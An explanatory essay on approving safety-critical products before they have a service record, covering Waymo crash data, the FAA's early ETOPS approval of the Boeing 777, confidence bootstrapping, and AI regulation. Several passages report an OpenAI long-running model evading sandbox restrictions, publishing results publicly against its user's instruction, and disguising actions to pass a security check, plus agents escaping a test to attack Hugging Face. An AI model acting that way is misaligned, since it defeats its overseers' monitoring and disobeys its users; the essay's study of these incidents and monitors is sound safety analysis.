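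OpenAI has since reported improvements. According to The Decoder, the company put GPT-5's reliability in longer and more challenging conversations at over 95% after an update. This figure doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because OpenAI makes these tests deliberately difficult and warns that their error rates don't represent normal traffic. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI announced further changes for risks that emerge gradually, so it evidently did not regard the problem as solved.

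### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's most recent account, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. Only a limited number of people inside the company could use it, under monitoring. OpenAI reports that the model behaved in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their computing environment, but this one often looked for a way round it.

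In one case, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then published its results on a public site although its user had told it to post them only inside the company. In another, it disguised its actions to get past a security check. Some steps looked acceptable on their own, and only the whole sequence showed what the model was trying to do.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop the session if needed. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks that followed.

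The small, closely monitored trial worked as intended, finding a new failure mode while few people could use the model. The weeks without incident that followed are harder to interpret because OpenAI did not report how many sessions they included or how long the sessions lasted. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate even an upper limit on the failure rate. The replays also covered situations that OpenAI already knew about.

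### Seven weeks in the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has measured how quickly new language models overtake old ones. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into a capability index and tracks which model ranks first. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then held the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

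The seven weeks measure how soon a customer who wants the most capable model has to switch to one with almost no record. A version can stay in use for longer, because a model that loses the lead stays in service and many people go on using it. Epoch AI counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and several leads would be moderately longer under a stricter rule.

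A product's name can be a poor guide to how long a system has been in service. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, all under the same name. A service record counted from May 2024 would therefore combine several versions that behaved differently.

Studies must last much longer than seven weeks to detect failures that develop slowly. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and used the same major version of its software throughout. More than 20 language models could take the lead in that time if each held it for seven weeks. By the time a language model trial of that length had a result, most hospitals would probably be using a different model.

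### Does the record carry over?

Developers can reasonably argue that much of an old version's safety record applies to the new one. Waymo's results best support this argument. Its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles and 82% fewer after 220.6 million. More than 95% of the miles in the later figure were new, and Waymo had expanded to more cities. The methods also changed, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but an advantage this large and steady is unlikely to come from only one version or one city.

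The opposite view is that each version starts with no record, because even a small change can introduce a new failure. OpenAI similarly concluded from the GPT-4o update that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Each change in that update had looked beneficial on its own, but the company suspects that the combination caused the trouble. The long-running model is an even clearer example, because earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, and a user relying on that record would have wrongly expected the new model to stop too.

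A steady average can hide an unsafe version. Suppose one Waymo update had doubled the rate of injury crashes and stayed in service for two weeks. The cars would have driven about 8 million miles in that time and had about six extra injury crashes, but the overall reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 81%.

Actuaries use a compromise called credibility weighting, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies to driverless cars that move into new conditions. In the simplest version, the estimated rate for a new area is Z times the area's own rate plus (1 − Z) times the rate elsewhere, and Z rises from 0 towards 1 as the area's record grows. Waymo had 0.93 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and about 0.70 elsewhere. If Z is 0.2, the estimate for Atlanta is about 0.75.

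The same weighting could be used for a new software version, but one value of Z can't suit every kind of failure. The old version's record is useful for common events that the update was unlikely to affect, such as a taxi's minor collisions. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, which the old version may not have had the chance to show, and about anything only the new version can do. Conservative Bayesian methods handle this more formally by including the assessor's confidence that the change made nothing worse. High confidence would be hard to justify for an update that lets a model work alone for days for the first time.

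### Missing denominators and selective reporting

Most companies with driverless cars don't publish enough data to calculate a crash rate. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, US rules require them to report crashes but not miles. Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not. If a company reports 40 crashes, its cars could be much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous, depending on whether they drove 40 million miles or 4 million.

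Even crash counts need careful interpretation. In 41% of the collisions Waymo had to report, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle changed speed by as much as 1 mph. Most human drivers would never report such a bump. A company that reports every one may look less safe than a company whose poorer sensors miss some.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* works around the missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. This lets it include every company that files reports, but it can't measure how often the cars crash. The mix can also mislead, as Waymo's own figures show. Its cars had 73 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 139. Yet these collisions made up about 47% of Waymo's injury crashes and only 16% of those expected of human drivers, because other types of crash fell even further. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude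 that Waymo's cars were especially prone to front-to-rear collisions.

Medical records have similar gaps. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of adverse events and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and found nothing about 826 of the 903 devices they studied. Yet makers had recalled 22 of those 826, just over half of all the recalled devices in the study. The absence of a report was therefore poor evidence that a device had no serious problem. The databases also don't record how many times doctors used each device, or what happened to most patients. The title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* summarises how little anyone knows about patient outcomes.

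Companies with poor results have less reason to publish them, so voluntary publication adds a bias. Waymo reduces this problem by updating its figures regularly and linking them to crash reports that the government publishes, so outsiders can check which crashes it counted. It also keeps earlier versions of the data available and explains changes of method (Waymo, 2025). However, Waymo still chooses the benchmark, and outsiders have to trust its count of miles.

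OpenAI's accounts of its failures are valuable partly because the company had little obligation to write them. But each describes a problem that OpenAI had noticed, understood and at least partly corrected by the time it published. The accounts omit problems that nobody noticed and any that the company preferred not to discuss. A developer that has published no such accounts may have had fewer failures, weaker monitoring or a more cautious legal department. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they disclose would penalise those that look hardest for failures and are most open about them.

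## Approving a product that has no service record

If a twin-engine airliner loses an engine over the ocean, it has to reach an airport on the remaining one. A US rule dating from 1953 therefore kept such aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, unless the FAA allowed them to go farther. The industry calls flights beyond that limit ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes. In 1995 the Boeing 777 entered service with permission to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, although no airline had yet carried passengers in one. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out what Boeing had to provide in place of a service record.

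### What the FAA normally required

The FAA had relaxed the 60-minute rule slowly. It first allowed 75 minutes, in the Caribbean in 1977, then 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988 (FAA, 2007). Under the 1988 guidance, as summarised in the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), a combination of airframe and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of reliable service across the world fleet to qualify for 120 minutes. It then needed at least a year of reliable operation at 120 minutes to qualify for 180. A fleet of 34 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about a year to reach 250,000 engine-hours.

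The main measure was how often crews had to shut an engine down in flight. The limit was about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute approval and 0.02, or one in 50,000 hours, for 180-minute approval. A fleet exactly at the stricter limit would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. Those are enough to estimate the rate roughly, and engineers can also learn from them what is going wrong.

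The FAA conceded in 1994 that, in general, only airline service had revealed the problems that certification missed. But several recent aircraft had been reliable from the start, and they had also shown few problems during certification. Boeing had applied for the 777's type certificate in 1990 and wanted the aircraft approved for long flights at the same time. The agency decided that this was feasible.

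### The five elements

The FAA accepted five kinds of evidence together and considered none of them sufficient alone. The first was design for reliability. Earlier aircraft had to be able to keep flying safely after an engine failure, so preventing shutdowns had not been a major design objective. For the 777, Boeing had to design the engines and their supporting systems so that faults would not cause a shutdown.

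Boeing also had to review the design, manufacturing and operating problems of its earlier aircraft and, as far as possible, those of equipment on other makers' aircraft. For each problem, it had to identify what would prevent a similar one on the 777. The FAA reasoned that removing the known causes of shutdowns would leave some margin for causes that nobody had foreseen.

The tests were unusually long. Airlines could choose among three engine types, and one engine of each type had to complete 3,000 cycles on the ground, with each cycle equivalent to one flight. One aircraft with each engine type then had to make at least 1,000 flights imitating airline service, with mechanics following the ordinary maintenance manuals. For at least 500 of those flights, the aircraft carried the engine from the 3,000-cycle test or another well-used one, because a ground test stand can't reproduce the effects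 of altitude on an aged engine.

To demonstrate reliability, an aircraft's failures during flight testing had to be similar in kind and frequency to those on aircraft already approved for 180 minutes. A board of FAA specialists judged whether they were. If a serious problem required a major redesign, the board could delay the approval or recommend a shorter distance from an airport.

Finally, Boeing had to track problems, correct every fault found in testing that could affect the safety of long flights, and show that each correction worked. The tracking continued for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service, so the FAA still collected the service record it had previously required before approval, but collected it afterward. During that period, a test engine of each type had to have more use than the most heavily used engines in the fleet, so that problems related to use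 would probably appear on the test stand first.

### The 3,000-cycle premise

The FAA based the length of the engine test on experience. On the aircraft it had already assessed for long flights, 99% of the problems that caused shutdowns had occurred within 3,000 cycles. It concluded that the tests would reveal "virtually all potential causes of inflight shutdowns".

The 99% figure does not fully support this conclusion, because it came from whole fleets, while the test used one engine of each type. If a seal fails within 3,000 cycles in one engine out of 100, a fleet with several hundred engines would almost certainly reveal the problem, but a single test engine would have only a 1% chance of revealing it. Taking the engine apart after the test improves the odds, because damage may be visible before anything fails. The figure also depends on how old the engines were. If few of them had run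 far beyond 3,000 cycles, later problems had little chance to appear in the count.

### Objections and the FAA's reply

Two of the seven commenters on the proposal opposed permission for 180 minutes before any airline service. One said that simulated experience had to be a suitable substitute for real experience, but did not specify how much service it wanted. The other would have allowed 120 minutes at once, and 180 after 20,000 engine-hours for an engine derived from an earlier one or 50,000 for an engine with new technology. The FAA replied that it had taken the limits of each element into account and that the five elements together made up for the missing service.

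The second proposal would have been a modest check. By the rule of three, 50,000 engine-hours without a shutdown give a 95% upper bound of 0.06 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, which is three times the limit for 180 minutes. The check could have exposed a poor engine, but it would have kept the 777 off some routes for several months.

A third commenter said that no completely new combination of aircraft and engine had been reliable enough for 180 minutes when it entered service, and that only products very similar to earlier ones had been. The FAA cited the Airbus A320 as a counterexample. Four months after its introduction, the A320's shutdown rate was 0.14 per 1,000 engine-hours, seven times the limit, and it took 16 months to fall to 0.02. But the fleet had only two shutdowns in its first two years, and the early rate was high because the aircraft had flown so few hours.

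The FAA was right that the early figure meant little, but the first acceptable figure also meant little. One shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours gives a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, but is also consistent with a true rate of almost 0.1. The A320's rate then stayed below the limit, which is better evidence, but nobody could have known that it would when the aircraft entered service.

The same commenter argued that the required reliability was too high to demonstrate statistically in a test programme. The FAA agreed, so it set no numerical shutdown rate for the tests. If the 1,000 test flights averaged two hours, they would total 4,000 engine-hours. An aircraft whose engines shut down at ten times the permitted rate would have a 45% chance of completing the flights without a shutdown.

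The FAA relied on a pattern from earlier programmes, in which aircraft that had few design problems during certification generally had few in service. When equipment proved less reliable than predicted, the cause was usually a basic fault in design or manufacture that a sufficiently thorough test could have found. This is a reasonable argument for testing hard and correcting every fault found, but it provides no estimate of how often the engines will fail.

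### What happened in service

Some 777 engines did shut down in flight. When the FAA reviewed the three 3,000-cycle tests in 2003, it found that a more thorough inspection of the used parts could have revealed most of the early engine problems. Inspectors had noticed some of the damage but classed it as minor, so nobody had to investigate how it might develop. The same kinds of damage later caused shutdowns and diversions.

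The test flights had also been too short to represent ocean crossings. Only 91 of the 1,000 flights had lasted two hours or more. Boeing and the FAA had favoured many short flights because shutdowns are most common during take-off and climb, but a short flight is unlikely to reveal a problem such as trapped water freezing after hours at altitude. The FAA proposed longer flights and a compulsory inspection of the dismantled engine. It also acknowledged that the flight tests were not long enough to assess wear-out at the end of an aircraft's life.

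The FAA kept the method despite the early shutdowns. In 2000 it allowed flights in the North Pacific up to 207 minutes from an airport, under certain conditions. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018) associates this step with the 777. The FAA reported in 2007 that shutdown rates had fallen to 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours or lower, half of what it had once thought possible. That figure covers airliners generally, so it does not show whether the 777 did better or worse than aircraft that had built up a service record first.

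### Three routes to approval

In 2007 the FAA turned its guidance into a regulation. Appendix K, which the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* reproduces, gives the maker of a two-engine aircraft three options:

| Route | Engine-hours in service before approval | Other main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Service experience | 250,000, or fewer if the FAA accepts other evidence | An acceptable shutdown rate, a review of every shutdown, and a test flight with an engine off |
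| Early approval | None | Lessons from earlier aircraft, design to prevent shutdowns, engine tests, long demonstration flights and problem tracking |
| Combination | 15,000 | The same as for early approval, but with the simpler test flight in place of the long demonstration flights |

The early route incorporates the lessons of the 777. Engineers must take the test engine apart completely, and the demonstration flights must include flights and diversions of the maximum length. The limit on shutdowns remains 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions of up to 180 minutes and falls to 0.01 for longer ones.

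The 15,000 hours in the combined route are weak statistical evidence. Even with no shutdowns, they give an upper bound on the shutdown rate of 0.2 per 1,000 hours, ten times the limit for 180 minutes. They can expose a badly flawed engine and show how the aircraft copes with ordinary airline use, but most of the confidence has to come from the engineering evidence.

An airline needs its own permission to fly the routes, even if the aircraft is approved. It can also get this permission in two ways. Boeing describes a slower method that starts at 75 or 90 minutes and takes about two years to reach 180, and an accelerated one that allows 180 minutes from the start if the airline has shown that its procedures work.

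### Why the substitution was credible

Most of the evidence for the 777 came from the service records of other aircraft. Engineers used those records to decide which faults to design out and how long to run the engines, and to estimate how many problems to expect in a normal test programme. The tests would have been much weaker evidence without this history. The FAA refused to distinguish between new and derivative engines, because makers had developed every jet engine since the first ones by keeping what worked and dropping what didn't.

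That argument is weaker for a part with no close predecessor. One commenter warned that lessons from earlier products are no longer fully effective once a new product differs enough from them. The FAA replied that general lessons still apply, such as designing connectors so that mechanics can't swap them by mistake. Such lessons are useful, but they would not reveal how a new material fails. The 787's lithium-ion batteries later failed far more often than Boeing had predicted.

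The FAA could also watch for engine shutdowns, a warning sign much milder than a crash. A shutdown is obvious to the crew, has to be reported, and usually ends in a safe landing on the other engine. Regulators could therefore count shutdowns and correct their causes before two engines failed on the same flight. If the shutdown rate rose too high, the FAA could order changes or withdraw its permission for long flights.

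### Starting small and expanding

A developer without such a history can begin with a few units and add more as the record grows. Companies commonly do this with driverless cars, and some AI developers release models in stages. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini work out how fast a developer can expand without exceeding a chosen level of risk. They call the process confidence bootstrapping.

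Their method estimates the chance of getting through a limited period of future operation without an accident. This takes far less evidence than showing that the long-run accident rate is very low.

The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no faults capable of causing a mishap. If it does have such faults, nobody knows how often they cause one, so the method uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst case. The worst case is a moderate failure rate, because a very unreliable system would probably have failed already and a very reliable one will probably survive the next period too.

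Suppose the developer wants to operate for k times as long as it already has. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived until now. Its chance of surviving the next period as well is xᵏ⁺¹, so the chance of a mishap in that period is

(1 − P)(x − xᵏ⁺¹) / [P + (1 − P)x].

The assessor uses the value of x that makes this largest. If P is 80% and k is 3, the worst value of x is about 0.61, and the chance of a mishap is about 10%. An assessor who accepts that risk can let the developer operate for three times as long as it has so far.

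Few people would claim that a driverless car has no dangerous faults at all. Bishop and colleagues therefore give an example in which the assessor is 80% confident that the car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. Each test car drives 10,000 km a month, so even 100 months of driving by one car would add only about 1% to the risk. If there are no mishaps, the schedule could be:

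| Month | Cars | Total car-months by the end | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

After the first month, the record supports another three car-months, so the company can run three cars for a month. After the second month it could run 12 cars, but it chooses nine. After the third month, the record supports another 39 car-months. If the company stays at nine cars, that allowance will last about 4.3 months, and it will keep growing as long as nothing goes wrong.

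The calculation gives little protection in the first month, because there is no record yet. In the worst case, a faulty car crashes on its first trip, so the risk is the full 20% that the assessor started with. Approval for that month has to rest on laboratory tests, simulation and driving on closed tracks.

The starting confidence also affects later stages. If only 40% confidence was justified at the start, the chance of a mishap in the next stage could be as high as 38%, not 10%. To be 95% confident about a future period as long as the past one, an assessor needs to start with about 82% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. The figure rises to 93% for a period ten times as long and to about 95% for one a hundred times as long, so the record adds almost nothing over the longest period.

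### How growth uses up the allowance

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster than a fixed one. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. Then t months of safe operation support only (√(k + 1) − 1) × t more months. If k is 3, one safe year supports one more year, compared with three for a fleet of constant size.

Sudden expansion has a larger effect. Bishop and colleagues imagine a company that runs five simple industrial vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. With a k of 5, the pilot supports 600 more vehicle-months, which would last the original five vehicles ten years but lasts only about ten months when the fleet grows at that rate. If the company adds three a month for the first year and ten after that, the remaining time never falls below about 15 months. This gives the company longer to notice a problem before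 it needs fresh evidence.

The method requires the system and its use to stay the same, so a new season or a software update needs separate evidence that the risk has not risen. The calculation by Bishop and colleagues also applies only to a record without mishaps, because a single mishap would invalidate the assumption that the system has no dangerous faults. They consider the method suitable for the whole life of a simple vehicle in a factory or mine, but only for the early use of a car on public roads.

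### Learning at the public's expense

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths, because human drivers would keep having crashes that moderately safer cars would avoid. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year in some region, and cars that are 10% safer could take over a tenth of the driving. The cars would prevent about ten deaths a year, so a ten-year delay would mean about 100 more deaths. Early use could also help developers improve the cars sooner.

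This argument depends on the car already being safer than the drivers it replaces, which an early record can't establish. In the three-month schedule above, the cars cover 130,000 km. Even if they killed people ten times as often as human drivers do, they would have about a 99% chance of driving that far without a death. A regulator could learn more from minor crashes and near misses, if it knew how they related to fatal crashes.

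*SCSC Talk* (2022), a talk abstract on the Safe Autonomy blog, rejects this kind of bootstrapping. It argues that expanding based on test exposure puts other road users at undue risk, even when the developer adds an argument that the system is probably perfect. It makes the same objection to releasing software updates in phases. It proposes basing expansion on the safety case instead of the distance driven. That might mean stopping when a car does something the safety case had ruled out, even if nobody is hurt.

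A trial of driverless taxis also endangers pedestrians, who, unlike the passengers, have not agreed to take part, while the company gains most directly if the trial succeeds. Bishop and colleagues' formula does not determine how much risk is acceptable. A company might accept a 10% chance of a mishap to reach the market a year earlier, while a public authority might refuse. The authority has good reason to set the limit itself and to require an independent check of the starting confidence, since an inflated figure would speed up the schedule.

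The calculation also assumes that the risk does not change with age, which makes slow failures a problem. Suppose the industrial vehicles have a sensor that fails dangerously after three years. By month 36 the maker has added 120 vehicles to the original five, and the fleet has completed 900 vehicle-months without a mishap. The formula would allow another 4,500 vehicle-months, just as the sensors in the first five vehicles begin to fail.

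The five pilot vehicles would at least fail first, two years before the oldest of the others. A developer can preserve this warning by using a few units more heavily than the rest, as the FAA required with the 777's test engines. But this works only for faults that depend on a unit's own age or use. If a change in the surroundings triggers the fault, it will affect old and new units at the same time.

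## How AI systems are approved while the evidence is short

When Boeing asked for early approval of the 777, it could draw on decades of experience with jet engines. Makers of AI systems have far less to draw on, but hospitals already use their software, driverless taxis carry passengers, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Regulators deal with the missing evidence in different ways:

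| Product | Before release | After release | What a change triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (US) | The FDA reviews most AI devices | The maker reports deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | A new submission if the change is significant, unless the FDA has agreed to it in advance |
| Aircraft (US and EU) | The aviation authority approves the design | Makers and airlines report failures, and the authority can order corrections | Approval of the change, with more scrutiny if it is major |
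| Driverless cars (US) | The maker certifies its own compliance, and some states require a permit | The company reports crashes and recalls faulty vehicles | Usually no new federal approval |
| Driverless cars (EU) | An authority audits the maker and tests the vehicle | The maker reports on safety in service | A review if the change affects the approval |
| The most powerful general-purpose models (EU) | The developer assesses the risks | The developer reports serious incidents | A revised risk assessment |
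| The most powerful general-purpose models (California) | The developer publishes its safety framework and a report on the model | The developer reports critical incidents | A new report if the change is substantial |

The general-purpose models reach the most people, yet neither the EU nor California requires anybody outside the company to approve one before release.

### Medical devices: agreeing to changes in advance

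A maker may want to retrain an AI device several times a year, and a full review each time would be slow. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and the agency reviews them with the device. FDA (2024) divides the plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers all three main routes to market.

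According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a maker that keeps to its plan needs no further approval for a change as long as the device remains safe and effective. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission. The FDA's guidance also has a section on version control, which RAPS (2024), a society of regulatory specialists, identified as new. Without version control, nobody could tell which version of a device had produced which part of its service record.

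Suppose a program flags bleeding on brain scans. Its plan lets the maker retrain it for new scanners if the new version still flags at least 95% of a fixed set of 400 scans that show bleeding. A version that flags exactly 380 would pass, and the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be about 7%. The maker can run this test overnight and will catch most bad updates. But if it tries ten retrained versions on the same 400 scans and keeps the best, that version's score will overstate its accuracy, because it was chosen partly by chance. The test also can't show how doctors will work with the program after a year.

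The FDA has no settled method for measuring how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use. In September 2025 it asked for advice on detecting changes in their performance, in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*. It has put its final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives on the "B-list" of its agenda, which is for lower-priority topics.

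Medical devices built on generative AI can take almost any question and give a different answer each time. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA asked in an August 2026 discussion paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. The monitoring might include repeating the original tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the output. The FDA also asked how a maker should detect when another company has changed the general-purpose model inside its device.

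One of the paper's options before release is "shadow deployment", in which the device works on real cases but nobody acts on its answers. This produces something close to a service record without endangering patients. It can reveal unusual cases that a prepared test lacked, but not how doctors change once they rely on the device. The paper doesn't commit FDA to anything, and the agency states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

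### Aircraft: freezing the model

Aviation authorities are stricter and must approve any change to an approved aircraft design, including its software. A model that kept learning in flight would continually change its own design. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety therefore separates "learned" AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The agency plans to start with low-risk uses and expand from there as it gains experience. The roadmap sets no requirements.

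In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for AI systems that assist a person or work alongside one, leaving more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and took comments until February 2026. Under EASA's approach, an applicant defines the conditions in which the model may operate, shows that the training data cover them, and tests the finished model on separate data. The applicant must also plan how to monitor safety in service.

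This can produce good evidence about accuracy in the stated conditions. It can't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave. The first uses therefore have to be ones where a mistake does little harm or where the pilot or another system can correct it.

### Road vehicles: audits and arguments

The US federal government does not approve cars before they go on sale. The maker certifies that the car meets federal standards, which contain little about how well software must drive. NHTSA can force a recall later. California also requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use, so it has a form of staged release.

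The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires approval by an authority, which tests the vehicle, examines the maker's safety case and audits how the maker manages safety. The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. By the rule of three, confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a death, or ten years for 1,000 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year. The authority can't check the target by road testing before approval, so it depends heavily on the maker's argument and on reports from vehicles in service. In January 2026 a United Nations working party agreed on a draft global regulation that combines much the same methods.

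Two voluntary documents describe what such an argument should contain. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists subjects that a safety case must address but does not set a mileage or a failure rate. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the case's assumptions hold in service. If a case assumes that the car detects pedestrians at 50 metres, the company should record how often it detects them only at a shorter distance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the existing car standards to parts that use AI, with particular attention to training data and monitoring after release.

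### General-purpose models: reports instead of approval

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

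California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may mean that people are seriously harmed first. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by generating the evidence that later laws will need.

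OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both laws and applies to the company's public models and to some internal ones that might evade human oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the EU reports on its most capable models, and will revise them when further training changes a model's abilities. At the recent rate, three or four new models could take the lead in that time.

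Both laws make a developer's reasoning easier to inspect. But neither sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum period of trial use, so a developer can make a poorly supported safety claim and still comply until somebody challenges it.

### How a safety case combines evidence

A safety case divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and explains why together they establish the whole claim. For example, a test may show how accurate a model is, and a trial may show whether people notice its mistakes, but neither result is enough alone. Reviewers should examine the argument that connects them as critically as the evidence.

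Imagine software that sorts the messages patients send to a clinic into urgent and routine. Nurses answer the urgent ones at once and read the rest by the end of the day. The clinic claims that fewer than one urgent message in 10,000 goes unnoticed until the next day. It argues that this can happen only if both the software and the nurses miss the urgency:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it | Depends on long-run behaviour nobody has observed? |
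|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000 | It recognised all 3,000 urgent messages from last year | The doctors who labelled the messages overlooked some urgent ones | No |
| Future messages will resemble last year's | The clinic serves the same patients | Patients start using chatbots to write their messages | **Yes** |
| Nurses catch at least 9 in 10 of the software's mistakes | In a four-week trial they caught all 30 mistakes that researchers had planted | After a year of seeing almost no mistakes, nurses skim the routine messages | **Yes** |

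The test results are good enough on the day of approval. The software had no misses in 3,000 messages, which gives a 95% upper bound of one in 1,000 on its miss rate. The nurses missed none of 30 planted mistakes, which gives a bound of just under one in ten on theirs. Multiplying the two gives a bound of one in 10,000 on the rate of mistakes that get past both, provided the planted mistakes were as easy to spot as real ones. The confidence that both bounds hold is at least 90%. If the nurses later catch only half the mistakes, the combined rate could rise to one in 2,000, and retesting the software would not reveal the increase.

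The clinic can't observe next year's nurses, but it can keep planting 30 mistakes a month. If the nurses' success rate fell to 80%, they would have about a one in 800 chance of catching all 30. If the test revealed a drop, the clinic could put every message back in one queue until it found the cause. The safety case still assumes that nurses will keep catching mistakes, but the clinic can now check that assumption and respond if it fails.

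### Asking less of the AI

The nurses also reduce what the clinic has to prove about the software. Engineers can get the same benefit by backing up an AI with a simpler machine. Suppose a small driverless bus may have no more than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If its safety depends entirely on the AI, the rule of three requires 30 million failure-free hours. If the bus also has a brake with its own radar, which stops it when something is in its path and fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, the AI may make up to one dangerous mistake in 10,000 hours. Showing that the AI meets this limit takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which twenty buses running day and night could complete in about two months.

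The brake must also be tested, on 3,000 demands without a failure. If the AI makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 hours, waiting for 3,000 real demands would take 30 million hours, as long as the test the brake was supposed to replace. Engineers therefore have to stage the demands on a test track, which is a valid shortcut only if the staged demands resemble the mistakes the AI actually makes.

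The backup must also be independent of the AI. If 1% of the AI's mistakes happen in heavy snow that also blinds the radar, the brake will fail on at least 1% of demands, and the bus will have ten times the permitted rate of dangerous failures. A limit on use that keeps the bus in the depot when it snows can remove this shared weakness. A speed limit would also help, because pedestrians are more likely to survive a slow collision. These limits work only if a person or a reliable sensor enforces them.

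A runtime monitor checks the AI while it operates and hands control to a simpler fallback if the inputs or proposed actions look unsafe. This requires the fallback to be safe. A bus can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a hospital that switches off its software needs doctors who can still do the work without it.

The same arithmetic is harder to apply to AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxes (restricted computing environments) alone. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors them. The company says it can't yet fully rely on alignment, meaning training that makes a model act as people intend.

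Unlike a bus's AI, which does not search for the radar's blind spots, an agent may look for ways around its monitor, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it disguised its actions. The agent's dangerous actions could then be concentrated among those the monitor misses, so multiplying the agent's failure rate by the monitor's could understate the risk. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, but like other red-teaming, this finds weaknesses without giving a failure rate.

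### The dispute over safety cases for frontier models

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) says that other British industries followed after their own disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil-platform explosion. Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and think people adopt the method mainly because it looks sensible. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 found that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

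Habli and colleagues propose a "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument, which links separate arguments about ethics, the complete system in its surroundings, and the AI models inside it. Much of the work on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) examines only whether a model has dangerous abilities or could escape control, before anybody knows where people will use it. Habli and colleagues consider that work essential but incomplete, because the same model creates different hazards in a hospital and in a search tool. Slow failures strengthen their point, because nobody could have discovered that the clinic's nurses were skimming by examining the model.

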